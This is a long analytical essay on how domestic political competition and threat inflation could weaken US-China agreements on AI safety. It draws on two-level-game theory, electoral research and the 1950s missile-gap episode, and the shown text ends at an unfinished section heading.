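# Domestic hawkish outbidding as a threat to international AI safety agreements

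## What outbidding is and which AI agreements it could affect

Hawkish outbidding occurs when politicians within a country compete by taking ever tougher positions on a foreign rival. Hawks are politicians who favour pressure or confrontation towards that rival, while doves favour compromise and cooperation. Outbidding is an old worry in arms control, and it may now matter for AI safety agreements. These include any commitment between governments to reduce dangers from advanced AI, from an incident hotline to a verified limit on development. Most of the concern is about the United States and China, where companies do most of the leading AI work.

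The suspected danger runs through four steps:

1. Candidates compete to look tough on the rival.
2. Threat estimates rise. A threat estimate is a stated judgement, official or not, of what the rival can do or will soon be able to do.
3. Supporting an agreement with the rival becomes costly, because opponents can call it weakness.
4. Politicians weaken the agreement, block it, or abandon it after it has taken effect.

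Any of these steps can fail. Voters may care more about other issues, so candidates gain little by looking tough. Intelligence agencies may keep to their figures despite what candidates say. A leader may judge an agreement worth the political damage, and enough legislators may support it. Hawkish pressure may even produce a better agreement. The historical and recent cases that follow test each step separately, because evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and a shrill campaign proves little about whether a treaty will survive.

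### Outbidding, sincere disagreement and correct warnings

Threat inflation means presenting a threat as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence available at the time supports, even if the claim later proves correct. A senator who warned of a Soviet weapon that never appeared did not inflate the threat if the intelligence of the day supported the warning.

Outbidding and threat inflation often go together, but either can happen without the other. For example, two candidates may compete over who would respond more harshly to a threat that both describe accurately. An official who isn't running for office may exaggerate a threat to protect a budget.

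In outbidding, a politician takes a harder position because a domestic competitor has done so. A legislator who opposes an agreement out of a settled belief that the rival state will cheat is not outbidding, because they would oppose it just as firmly without a challenger. Motives are hard to observe, so the evidence is usually indirect, such as the timing of a statement, private papers, or whether a politician's claims change when the intelligence does. Hawkish warnings are also sometimes correct, and if the rival is ahead or does intend to cheat, a hawk who stops a bad agreement has served the country, whatever the motive.

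Political scientists first used the term "outbidding" for ethnic parties that compete for the votes of a single community and drive one another to extremes. *Extremist outbidding in ethnic party systems is not inevitable* (Mitchell, Evans and O'Leary, 2009) argues from Northern Ireland that power-sharing institutions can reward parties for defending their community's identity loudly while bargaining pragmatically over resources. Colaresi's *Scare Tactics* applies the idea to relations between states. In what he calls "rivalry outbidding", elites who benefit from fear of an enemy add to the domestic pressure to continue the rivalry. Where that pressure combines with a demand to change the status quo, leaders may come to prefer even a risky escalation to cooperation.

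### The two-level game

Domestic disputes affect international negotiations because the same leader has to deal with both. In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, Putnam (1988) described international bargaining as a two-level game. The leader faces foreign counterparts at one table and legislators, party figures, government agencies and interest groups from their own country at the other. A concession that makes sense at the foreign table may be ruinous at the domestic one.

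Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision that an agreement needs to take effect, not just the formal approval of a treaty. Japan's military, for example, had a special say of this kind over the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A government's win-set is the set of all possible agreements that would win the necessary domestic support in a yes-or-no decision. Two governments can reach an agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

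In a hypothetical example, every possible deal falls on a scale from 0, the deal Washington would like best, to 100, the deal Beijing would like best. The Senate would accept anything from 0 to 60 and the Chinese leadership anything from 40 to 100, so deals between 40 and 60 are possible. If hawkish pressure lowers the Senate's upper limit to 50, a deal is still possible, and it will be better for the United States because only deals from 40 to 50 remain. If the pressure continues until the Senate will accept nothing above 30, the two ranges no longer overlap and no deal is possible.

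Domestic pressure can improve an agreement or destroy it, depending on how far it goes and how much the other side can concede. Negotiators use this pressure deliberately. During the Panama Canal talks of the 1970s, Putnam recounts, the American secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that any treaty would have to satisfy at least 67 senators. Politicians who outbid each other at home, however, are trying to beat their rivals rather than reach a particular agreement, so they may demand more than the other side can concede.

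A small win-set also creates a risk of what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it approved at home. Fear of this failure can do as much damage as the failure itself. A government that doubts its partner can deliver will ask for more in return. Negotiators who expect a rejection may give up before anyone votes, as happened when the American and Iranian governments' arms-for-hostages dealings became public. This makes the effect of outbidding hard to measure, because the agreements it prevents may never reach a vote.

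Putnam found that hawks obstruct agreements most when people at home want the same things from the rival and disagree mainly about how much to risk for them. His standard example is arms control, where no senator complains that a treaty cuts the other side's missiles too deeply, so nearly all the pressure on the negotiator comes from hawks. When domestic interests are more mixed, division can help an agreement, because some people at home have their own reasons to want what the other government is asking for. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, for example, a powerful minority inside each of the main governments already favoured the policy that the other governments were demanding.

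AI agreements probably fall somewhere between the two. A limit on AI development would bind a rival, as an arms treaty does, but it would also restrain companies at home. Some people would welcome that restraint whatever they thought of China, for instance because they fear mass unemployment. An AI agreement could therefore have domestic supporters that missile treaties lacked.

According to Putnam, a leader may talk up a danger, such as a "missile gap", to show foreign negotiators that the country is resolute. But such talk may have "irreversible effects on constituents' attitudes" and make a later compromise harder to ratify. In his view, then, even a leader who wants an agreement can help to make it unpopular.

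Leaders can also block agreements themselves. Putnam cites evidence that perhaps 80 per cent of the Senate and of the public in 1919 would have accepted the Treaty of Versailles with certain reservations. Britain and France were ready to accept those reservations, but President Woodrow Wilson was not. A treaty's failure in the Senate is therefore weak evidence of outbidding unless we also know who refused which terms.

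### How the United States makes and leaves agreements

The size of a win-set depends partly on voting rules, and the American rule for treaties is strict. Two thirds of the senators present and voting must consent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can block it. If ten are absent, it needs 60.

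A treaty can fail at points other than the final Senate vote. The Foreign Relations Committee may decline to act, and the treaty then stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. On the floor, senators can amend the text or attach reservations by a simple majority. Because the other government must agree to any change in the text, senators who don't want to vote against a popular treaty can instead add terms that the rival will refuse. In a passage from his memoirs that Putnam quotes, Jimmy Carter complained that many treaties are never considered by the Senate because a small group holds an effective veto.

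*International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023) reports estimates that more than 90 per cent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which a president makes without Senate consent to a treaty. Presidents also make political commitments, which carry moral and diplomatic weight but are not legally binding. The main forms compare as follows.

| Form | Whose approval it needs | How the United States can leave |
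|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting, then the president | In modern practice the president withdraws alone; the Supreme Court has never settled whether the Constitution allows it |
| Executive agreement backed by Congress | Both houses, through an ordinary law | The law behind the agreement may set the terms; presidents also claim a power to withdraw alone |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, acting on powers the Constitution gives the office | The president withdraws alone |
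| Political commitment | The president | The president withdraws alone |

If a president avoids the Senate vote by making an agreement alone, the next president can also drop it alone, so the danger from outbidding moves from the ratification debate to the following election campaign. Treaties differ less in this respect than they used to. In the nineteenth century Congress and the president shared the power to end treaties, but since the twentieth presidents have usually ended them alone. In 2020 the Justice Department asserted that Congress could not even require advance notice. A treaty's remaining protection is largely political, because two thirds of the Senate voted for it and some of those senators will still be there to object.

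The lighter forms are not available for every kind of agreement. A 1961 law, as amended, generally bars the government from accepting militarily significant limits on American forces or armaments except through a treaty or further legislation. Congress met this requirement for the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons by passing a law. It is unclear whether a cap on AI training would count as a limit on armaments, but opponents would surely say that it did. Under State Department guidelines, officials choosing between a treaty and an executive agreement must also consider whether the commitment affects the nation as a whole and whether Congress would have to pass new laws to carry it out. Both would probably be true of a binding limit on what private AI companies may build, which would weigh against using a lighter form.

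### What a rival could gain by cheating

Some AI safety agreements give domestic opponents much more to attack than others. One way to rank them is by how much the rival state would gain from secretly violating them.

An incident channel is the least exposed to outbidding. It is a hotline or standing arrangement through which governments tell each other about dangerous AI failures. A government that kept silent about an accident would avoid embarrassment and might leave the other side unprepared, but it would not make its own AI more powerful. An American politician who supports such a channel risks little beyond being accused of talking to the enemy.

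Governments might also agree on shared testing methods, such as how to check whether an AI system can help someone build a biological weapon, or on what counts as an incident worth reporting. A cheat could save some time and money by skipping the tests or hiding the results, but the more serious objection is that even honest cooperation could give a rival useful information. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether several kinds of joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage. It judges written protocols, and research into ways of verifying claims about AI systems, to be easier to cooperate on than joint evaluations and shared infrastructure. Testing an AI for knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons can reveal what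 the testers know. A hawk could therefore accept shared protocols and still reasonably object to joint testing.

There is a precedent for sharing safety methods with an enemy. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The designs were simple enough to explain without disclosing anything sensitive about the weapons, and a Soviet accident would also have been a problem for the United States.

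A state has more to gain from breaking a promise to keep weapons under human control, because it might hope to react faster in a war. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and AI was on the agenda again at the 2026 summits. The temptation to cheat is limited for nuclear weapons, since a machine's mistake could destroy the state that relied on it. It is stronger for drones and other conventional weapons, where speed wins engagements and a mistake does less damage. Compliance is also hard to check from outside, because the difference between a weapon that waits for human approval and one that does not may be in its software.

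Limits on development itself are at the top. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft pact under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Several well-known models of 2025 had already passed the upper limit. Governments would track AI chips from the factory onwards, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored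 site. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the hardware.

These measures are needed because the reward for cheating could be enormous. If one side stopped and the other ran a secret project, the cheater might gain a lead in the most important technology of the period, and the honest side might find out too late to recover. Each party would want to confirm that the other had no such project, using its own intelligence services as well as inspectors.

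A development limit exposes its supporters to hawkish attacks more than any other kind of AI agreement. Hawks can warn of a hidden Chinese data centre, a claim that is frightening, hard to disprove and, if true, a good reason to vote no. Supporters then have to defend inspections that may rely largely on secret intelligence. The drawbacks at home are also easy to see. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, put sensitive information at risk through inspections, and burden industry and financial markets. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist. Because a binding limit would probably have to pass through Congress, its supporters there would have to cast recorded votes that a later challenger could use against them.

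A high estimate of China's strength can also support the case for an agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They took this as a reason to bring China into an agreement, since a pause by one country would achieve so little. A hawk can take the same estimate as a reason never to pause. The two sides disagree about what would happen without an agreement, which Putnam says people consider when they decide whether to ratify one. Someone who expects the United States to win a race will see little harm in having no deal, while someone who expects the race to end in disaster for both countries will think a deal is more urgent if China is a strong rival.

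## Why electoral competition can reward toughness

A politician may use a high estimate of China's strength to argue for or against an agreement, depending partly on which argument wins votes. Supporting an agreement may still lose votes when the agreement is popular. Voters may punish a leader who cooperates with a rival that does not reciprocate, and they may see a tough policy as a sign of a strong leader even when they dislike the policy.

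### The price of unreturned cooperation

In rivalry outbidding, elites who gain from fear of an enemy accuse the leader in office of giving in to that enemy. The leader can defend the cooperative policy or adopt a tougher one, which may provoke the enemy into behaviour that makes the accusation look justified. Colaresi does not think this cycle is inevitable. If leaders resist the pressure to escalate, a worsening situation can push them towards cooperation.

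Leaders will only give way to hawkish pressure if they have something to fear from looking soft. In *When Doves Cry*, Colaresi (2004) tested whether looking soft puts leaders at risk of losing office. He used data from 1950 to 1990 and event history methods, which here estimate how a leader's chance of losing office changes over time and with circumstances. He defined doves as leaders who offered cooperation to a rival state and got none in return, and hawks as leaders who took a harder line. He found strong evidence that doves were more likely to lose power.

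This finding concerns failed cooperation and does not show that voters remove leaders whose overtures succeed. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because leaders choose when to take the risk. A leader already in trouble may try a peace initiative as a last resort, in which case the weakness came before the initiative. But leaders who expect to lose office over an offer may never make one, so the historical data would miss the cases where that fear was strongest.

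An experiment avoids this problem, because the researchers decide what the imaginary government does. Davies and Johns (2016), in *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation*, ran such an experiment in a British survey. Respondents judged their government's policy towards a country that was starting to acquire nuclear weapons and seemed to threaten Britain. Some policies were hawkish, while others offered the country a reward for changing course. Respondents generally preferred policies that worked, but they were more forgiving of failure when the policy had been hawkish.

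A leader who thinks every option will probably fail therefore has a reason to choose the hawkish one, even if an inducement is slightly more likely to work. Davies and Johns suggest this is why governments tend to avoid inducements.

An arms agreement is less one-sided than an inducement. Each government's restraint normally depends on the other's, so either can stop complying if the other cheats. Voters might forgive a failed agreement more readily than a failed inducement, particularly if inspectors catch the cheating early. That is a guess, though, and an opponent could still say that the president had trusted the wrong people.

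### Issues and images

Toughness can help a candidate even when no cooperative gesture has failed. In *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, Friedman starts from the fact that many presidents face crises nobody discussed during the campaign. Candidates also can't announce in advance how they would handle a negotiation, because the other side would take advantage. Voters therefore have good reason to judge a candidate's character as well as the candidate's promises. Most voters don't follow foreign policy closely, but they have plenty of practice judging strangers.

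One quality voters look for is strength, which Friedman defines as a disposition to promote the national interest vigorously and not to back down when challenged by an adversary. Hawkish positions are an easy way to show strength. A candidate can claim to be standing up to an enemy by demanding more weapons or bigger concessions from the other side, but has to explain why accepting a compromise isn't a retreat. A candidate faces an issue-image trade-off when voters prefer a position that doesn't make the candidate look strong.

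Voters can have good reason to reward toughness. If weak leaders invite aggression, voters should want a strong president, and a candidate's policies are among the few clues to how strong that candidate would be.

Friedman looked for the pattern in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. In presidential election years since 1980, voters have reported where they and the candidates stand on defence spending. The median voter wanted spending to stay the same in every such year except 1980. Between 1980 and 2008, voters also rated the candidates' personal qualities on a four-point scale, which gave Friedman 8,480 respondents to analyse. Those who saw a difference between the candidates on defence rated the more hawkish one an average of 0.34 points higher for strong leadership.

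Some of that gap might come from party loyalty or from agreement with the hawkish policy. Friedman controlled for both, along with ideology, gender, race and the particular election, and a smaller link remained. A one-standard-deviation increase in the perceived difference over defence spending went with a 0.07-point rise in perceived strength, compared with 0.51 points for party loyalty.

Respondents were also more likely to vote for the candidate they saw as more hawkish, even with the same controls. Friedman estimates that perceived strength accounts for 49 per cent of this advantage, though the margin of error runs from a quarter to all of it. Perceptions of other qualities, such as compassion or knowledge, explained little or none of it.

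Because surveys like this can't prove that the tough position caused the good impression, Friedman also ran an experiment in the spring of 2021. In it, 1,000 people rated imaginary presidential candidates online. Each candidate held five foreign policy positions, drawn at random from a list covering 26 issues, including American troops in Afghanistan, sanctions on Russia and relations with Cuba. Each extra hawkish position raised the candidate's perceived strength by 0.08 points on a four-point scale. Candidates with five hawkish positions scored 0.41 points higher than candidates with five dovish ones, which is more than half a standard deviation. Yet respondents agreed with the hawkish candidates no more than with the dovish ones.

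The hawkish position made candidates look stronger on all 26 issues. For instance, candidates who wanted to keep troops in Afghanistan scored 0.20 points higher on strength than those who wanted to withdraw. Respondents seemed to agree less with the candidates who wanted to stay, by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, but that difference could be due to chance. The link between hawkishness and strength appeared among Democrats, Republicans and independents, and it held when people rated candidates from their own party, as they would in a primary. It did not appear reliably among Black respondents, possibly because the sample included too few of them.

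The experiment measured impressions and agreement, not votes. Respondents also rated one candidate at a time, so the results can't show how voters react when two candidates try to outdo each other. Friedman did find, however, that advisers to John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign saw an unpopular military build-up as a way to make him look strong.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical close race, two candidates must decide whether to support an agreement their country has negotiated with a rival country. Using invented numbers, supporting the agreement rather than opposing it gains a candidate 4 points because most voters like it, but loses 7 points because the candidate seems less strong. That is a net loss of 3 points, so a candidate who only wants to win will oppose a policy that most voters favour.

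At first both candidates support the agreement and the race is tied. Baker believes in the agreement and would happily leave it out of the campaign. Then Adams opposes it and takes a 3-point lead. Baker can restore the tie by opposing it too, or can go further. Each row of the table shows what a candidate gains or loses by moving one step beyond the position in the row above while the opponent's position stays the same.

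| New position | Effect on the issue | Effect on perceived strength | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes the agreement | −4 | +7 | +3 |
| Also calls for new sanctions | −5 | +7 | +2 |
| Also wants to end all talks with the rival | −8 | +7 | −1 |

Having given up the agreement, Baker has little reason to stop there and calls for sanctions as well. This puts Baker 2 points ahead until Adams does the same. Neither candidate proposes ending all talks, because that would lose more support than it won. The bidding stops with the race tied again and neither candidate supporting the agreement.

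Baker's reply is outbidding even if Adams sincerely thought that the agreement was bad.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If voters cared enough about the issue that supporting the agreement gained a candidate 8 points instead of 4, Adams would lose a point by attacking it and would have no reason to do so. If a respected hawk endorsed the agreement and the loss on perceived strength fell from 7 points to 3, supporting it would be the winning position. Party loyalty also matters, because a candidate can't win many votes either way if few voters are willing to change sides. Friedman's studies support the direction of the effects in this example, but they don't estimate how much support a candidate would gain or lose over a real agreement.

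### Why hawks find it easier to make peace

Richard Nixon had built his political reputation on anti-communism before he went to Beijing as president in 1972 to improve relations with China. The saying "only Nixon could go to China" expresses the idea that voters trust a hawk who makes peace more than a dove who does the same. Scholars call this the hawk's advantage.

Kenneth Schultz examined the idea in a 2005 article, *The Politics of Risking Peace*, using a model with two periods and an election between them. In the first period, a leader decides whether to risk cooperating with a rival state, which may cooperate in return or take advantage. Voters at home don't know exactly what their leader wants or how trustworthy the rival is, so they have to infer both from what happens. They then elect the leader who will deal with the rival in the second period.

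A committed dove would make a cooperative gesture to almost any rival. If the rival exploits it, voters can expect the dove to repeat the mistake, which gives them reason to prefer a hawk. An extreme hawk won't cooperate however good the prospects are. A moderate hawk will cooperate if the rival seems likely enough to respond, and voters can count on the same leader to be firm if the rival cheats. Moderate hawks are therefore the most likely to start cooperation, because they are willing to try it and a failure would do them less harm at the polls. Melnick and Smith (2022), in *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, trace several results of this kind to hawks' greater credibility on policy.

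In *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, Mattes and Weeks (2019) used survey experiments to test whether voters reason this way. They found that hawks were in a better position at home than doves to begin improving relations with an enemy. This seems to be because voters are more confident that a conciliatory policy is sound when a hawk proposes it, and because they see a hawk who proposes one as a moderate.

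Voters can learn more about a rival when a hawk signs an agreement than when a dove does. To take another invented example, suppose voters think there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival would honour an agreement, and they believe that their leader is better informed. A dove would sign whether or not the rival was trustworthy, so the voters' estimate would stay at 50 per cent. A hawk would have an 80 per cent chance of signing if the rival were trustworthy and a 20 per cent chance if it were not, so voters could raise their estimate to 80 per cent if the hawk signed.

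A dove may be able to gain some of this credibility. Dovish presidents face a credibility gap when they call for arms reductions, but according to the model of arms control approval in *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), they can overcome it by getting informed legislators to endorse the agreement.

In the model, a president can win an endorsement with side payments, which are benefits offered in return for support, such as money for weapons that the legislators want. The "premium" of the title is the extra that a dove has to offer. For example, a dovish president might get an AI agreement through the Senate only by promising more money for military AI. That spending could undo part of what the agreement was meant to achieve.

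The hawk's advantage is also limited because the leaders who could most easily sell an agreement often don't want one. As Kreps and colleagues point out, the words "hawk" and "dove" would lose their meaning if leaders regularly acted against type. Some studies find leaders who did act against type, while others find that leaders mostly behave as their reputations suggest. A rival government may also suspect that a hawk's sudden offer of peace is a trick.

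### How the competition reaches threat estimates

Adams and Baker competed over policy without exaggerating the rival's strength. But a tough policy is easier to justify when the enemy seems strong, so politicians who want one have a reason to prefer high threat estimates. In principle, open debate should discredit weak claims, including exaggerated estimates. Scholars call this the marketplace of ideas.

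Chaim Kaufmann's 2004 article *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* examines why this did not happen before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. This was partly because a president controls the government's secrets, so journalists, opposition politicians and outside experts can't check the intelligence behind a claim. Much of the public also assumes that the White House knows more than its critics.

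Officials who control secrets can also choose to release the evidence that suits them. In 2002 the Bush administration publicised Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which it said were parts for machines to enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, but their view got much less attention. Readers of the official statements could have learned accurate facts about the attempted purchases and still been misled about what the government's own experts thought.

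Kaufmann also counts repeatedly assuming the worst about uncertain questions as a sign of threat inflation. Each assumption may be defensible, but together they can produce a very unlikely picture. Suppose an estimate of a rival's arsenal depends on four unknowns: how many factories it has, how much each can make, how reliable the weapons are and when they will be ready. If the worst case has a 30 per cent chance on each, and the four are independent, the chance that all four are true is less than 1 per cent. An official who combines them into a single forecast can still truthfully say that each assumption was plausible.

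Worst-case thinking is useful to military planners, who need to know what the country would face if things went badly. Preparing for a threat that never appears may do less harm than failing to prepare for one that does. Worst-case thinking becomes threat inflation when someone presents the worst case to the public as the likely one.

Kaufmann's argument is mainly about presidents. A challenger can't declassify anything but can still benefit from secrecy. An incumbent may be unable to publish reassuring intelligence without revealing how the government got it, and must then ask voters to take it on trust.

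Competition may also influence the experts who advise politicians, if those experts worry about their careers. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) conducted more than 50 interviews with American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. Many participants described "hawkflation" or "groupthink" in Washington, and about a quarter of those surveyed reported instances of professional pressure. However, the study also found a noticeable range of opinion on China, despite the common worry about a rigid consensus in Washington. Its results concern attitudes and careers, and don't establish that pressure changed anyone's estimates. Showing that would require comparing what analysts wrote with the information they had at the time.

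### When a hawkish opposition improves the deal

The threat of losing an election to a hawk can give a dove more bargaining leverage abroad. In *Hawks, Doves, and International Cooperation*, Clare argues that foreign adversaries would rather deal with a dove in future, so they have a reason to offer concessions that help the dove stay in office. Clare's empirical results support this argument, showing that doves had more leverage when they negotiated in the presence of a hawkish opposition. But if a rival's leaders think that a hawk will win the next election regardless and tear up the agreement, they gain little by offering the dove concessions.

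Melnick and Smith use a formal model to work out when electoral pressure has this effect. A foreign government offers the home country a deal before the home country's election, and may face a different leader afterwards. Let x be the size of the home country's concession, from 0 to 1. A deal is worth θ − x² to a home leader, where θ is the value the leader places on having an agreement at all. Having no deal is worth zero.

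In the paper's numerical example, θ is 1/2 for the dove and 1/4 for the hawk, and the foreign government can ask for a concession of 1/3 or 2/3. The larger concession is worth 1/2 − 4/9 to the dove, just above zero, and 1/4 − 4/9 to the hawk, below zero. Without an election, the dove would accept either concession and the hawk only the smaller one.

After the election, the winner can try to renegotiate an existing deal, or receive a new offer if there isn't one. The final concession depends on who wins.

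| Before the election | Final concession if the dove wins | Final concession if the hawk wins |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Concession of 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Concession of 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the hawk would rather have no deal than concede 2/3, so the foreign government believes the hawk's threat to leave. Because the foreign government prefers any deal to none, it makes the whole concession itself. The dove can't credibly make the same threat, because it slightly prefers conceding 2/3 to having no deal.

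Now suppose a dove is in office and voters look ahead to what each candidate would obtain. If the dove concedes 2/3, voters will see that the hawk could get the same agreement without conceding anything. The dove therefore has an electoral reason to refuse and hold out for a deal that concedes only 1/3. Competition from the hawk gives the home country better terms, and the agreement will survive a change of government because either candidate would keep it.

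A hawk in office would be content with a concession of 1/3, but that deal would remove the hawk's advantage at the election because the dove would keep the same terms. The hawk can preserve the advantage by making no deal, or by conceding 2/3 and renegotiating after the election. A hawk may therefore sign a softer agreement than a dove would. Melnick and Smith say that such a deal would be rare if the election did not depend on it, but that electoral incentives can make it attractive to both sides.

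The results change if voters look back and ask only whether the incumbent's deal was better than no deal. If they like agreements enough to approve of even the large concession, signing the deal helps the dove win. If they are more hawkish, signing it hurts the dove's chances, and the dove again bargains harder. When an election is very close, the foreign government often prefers to wait and see who wins.

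The model may overstate how well a hawk's threats work. Its foreign government always gives way to a believable threat, but a real one might refuse out of pride or because it doubts that any new terms would last. The hawk's threat to leave would then end the agreement. The model also leaves out the foreign government's domestic politics. Goldfien observes in *To Agree or Not to Agree* that research in this area concentrates on leaders who answer to voters, although most rivalries include at least one leader who doesn't.

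### How AI might change voters' reactions

The studies above deal mostly with defence budgets, troops, sanctions and nuclear weapons. Voters may see an AI agreement differently, including in what they count as a show of strength.

Friedman defines hawks partly by their reluctance to compromise with other countries, so by that definition any joint limit on AI would look soft. But he accepts that politicians can look strong without hawkish policies. President Joe Biden, for example, presented the withdrawal from Afghanistan as proof that he was willing to make hard decisions. A candidate who supported an AI agreement could claim to be standing up to powerful technology companies or forcing China to accept inspectors. If voters believed this, the 7-point loss in the worked example might shrink or even become a gain. Opponents would say the candidate was limiting America's freedom to act, and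 we can't tell from these studies which description voters would accept.

How much candidates gain from taking a tough position on the issue is just as uncertain. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that 53 per cent of Americans favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40 per cent in 2024. Among Democrats the figure was 66 per cent, up 19 points, while Republicans continued to favour limiting China's rise. The question was about China policy in general, and someone who wants more trade with China may still oppose sharing control over AI.

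If opinion on an AI agreement followed the same party lines, a Democratic candidate would gain more by supporting it but would probably also be more likely to be accused of weakness. A Republican president could benefit from the hawk's advantage in a general election, but might first have to win a primary in which many voters opposed the policy itself.

Voters may also be slower to penalize a president for unreturned cooperation on AI. They can see when a rival country ignores an offer to close military bases, but a secret breach of a limit on AI training might stay hidden for years. And if voters believed a political opponent's accusation of cheating, they could penalize a president whose rival had complied.

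## The missile gap and the 1963 test ban

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building long-range nuclear missiles much faster than the United States. This "missile gap" did not exist, but John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960 and won. In 1963 he persuaded the Senate to approve a treaty with the Soviet Union that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The exaggerated threat had helped shape an election, but it did not make agreement with the Soviet Union impossible.

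### From Sputnik to the 1960 election

In August 1957 the Soviet government announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. On 4 October it used a modified ICBM to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his country was producing missiles "like sausages".

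President Dwight Eisenhower had asked a committee of outside experts, led by H. Rowan Gaither, to assess American defences. The committee's findings leaked that November (Manpearl 2016, *Presidential Elections*). It thought the Soviet Union had probably overtaken the United States in developing ICBMs, and that the danger might become critical by 1959 or early 1960. Its members had not seen the photographs of Soviet missile factories taken by the U-2, a secret American spy plane.

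In the same month, the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgement with any dissents in footnotes. They thought the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier mistake. In the mid-1950s Air Force analysts predicted a "bomber gap", with about 500 Soviet long-range bombers by the early 1960s, because they had calculated that an attack on the United States would need roughly that many. CIA economists then worked out from the numbers painted on the aircraft's tails that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten. After Sputnik the agencies gave up the bomber forecast, but they still assumed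 that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy American forces in a surprise attack, so they predicted 500 missiles instead.

Public claims went further. In the summer of 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop, a friend of Kennedy's, predicted that the Soviet Union would have 1,000 ICBMs in 1961 and 2,000 in 1963. Kennedy, then running for re-election to the Senate, accused the administration of putting its budget ahead of national security. Senator Stuart Symington, who also hoped to be the Democratic candidate for president in 1960, told Eisenhower that the intelligence agencies were misleading him.

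Symington's informant was Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of America's Atlas missile. Lanphier claimed that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. An interagency committee investigated and found only the six tests the CIA already knew about. Lanphier objected that six tests were far too few for a country about to deploy hundreds of missiles. He was right about that, but over the following months CIA analysts realized that their count was correct and the forecast of hundreds of missiles was wrong.

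US intelligence agencies lowered their forecast of Soviet missiles only gradually. In February 1960 they still expected 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961, while Army and Navy intelligence expected just 50. The reductions looked to Senator Stuart Symington like a trick to justify low defence spending, and he said that "the intelligence books have been juggled so the budget books may be balanced."

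Kennedy said the country was "gambling with our survival", though he did not accuse the administration of deliberate deception. In a televised debate with Richard Nixon, the vice president and Republican candidate, he predicted that the Soviet Union would have more missiles than the United States within a few years. According to Burkee (2004), 47 per cent of Americans in 1960 believed the Russians were ahead in producing missiles and rockets.

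It is hard to say how many votes the missile gap argument won. Manpearl notes that Kennedy went from roughly level in the polls to six points ahead during October, while he was making the argument across the country. But the candidates were also arguing about many other issues, and the final result was extremely close. Manpearl doubts that an intelligence question has ever decided a presidential election. The call for a military build-up may still have helped Kennedy's image, as his advisers hoped.

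As a member of the administration under attack, Nixon had to say that the country was safe, so he did not try to outbid Kennedy on missiles. The National Security Archive's *Into Politics With Kennedy and Johnson* describes a clearer case of outbidding, over Cuba. Nixon had criticised Kennedy for being unwilling to defend two small islands off the Chinese coast. To go back on the offensive, Kennedy's staff put out a statement calling for help to Cubans trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. Nixon knew that the government was secretly planning to do this. To protect the secret, he attacked the idea as dangerously irresponsible.

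### What Eisenhower could not publish

Eisenhower had good reasons to doubt the missile gap. An aide had reviewed the earlier bomber estimates for him and found they rested on false assumptions about Soviet factories. A radar station in Turkey was tracking Soviet missile tests, and the U-2 flights had found no sign of a large missile force. No one in Congress knew about the U-2. His secretary of state recommended revealing its findings, but Eisenhower thought the loss of intelligence and the diplomatic damage would be too great.

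After Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960, the flights were no longer secret, but Eisenhower still refused to publish the evidence. According to Manpearl, he feared that exposing Khrushchev's boasts as false would push him into building the missiles he claimed to have.

The evidence was also weaker than later accounts often suggest. The National Park Service, for example, credits spying and U-2 photographs with proving that the Soviet missile force was small. But Bird and Bird point out that the U-2 never photographed most of the places where missiles might have been. Even if Eisenhower had published all the evidence he had, Air Force officers could still have said that the missiles were somewhere else. He had also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for an arms control agreement. His wish to cooperate thus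 slowed the search for facts that could have ended the scare.

### What Kennedy had been told

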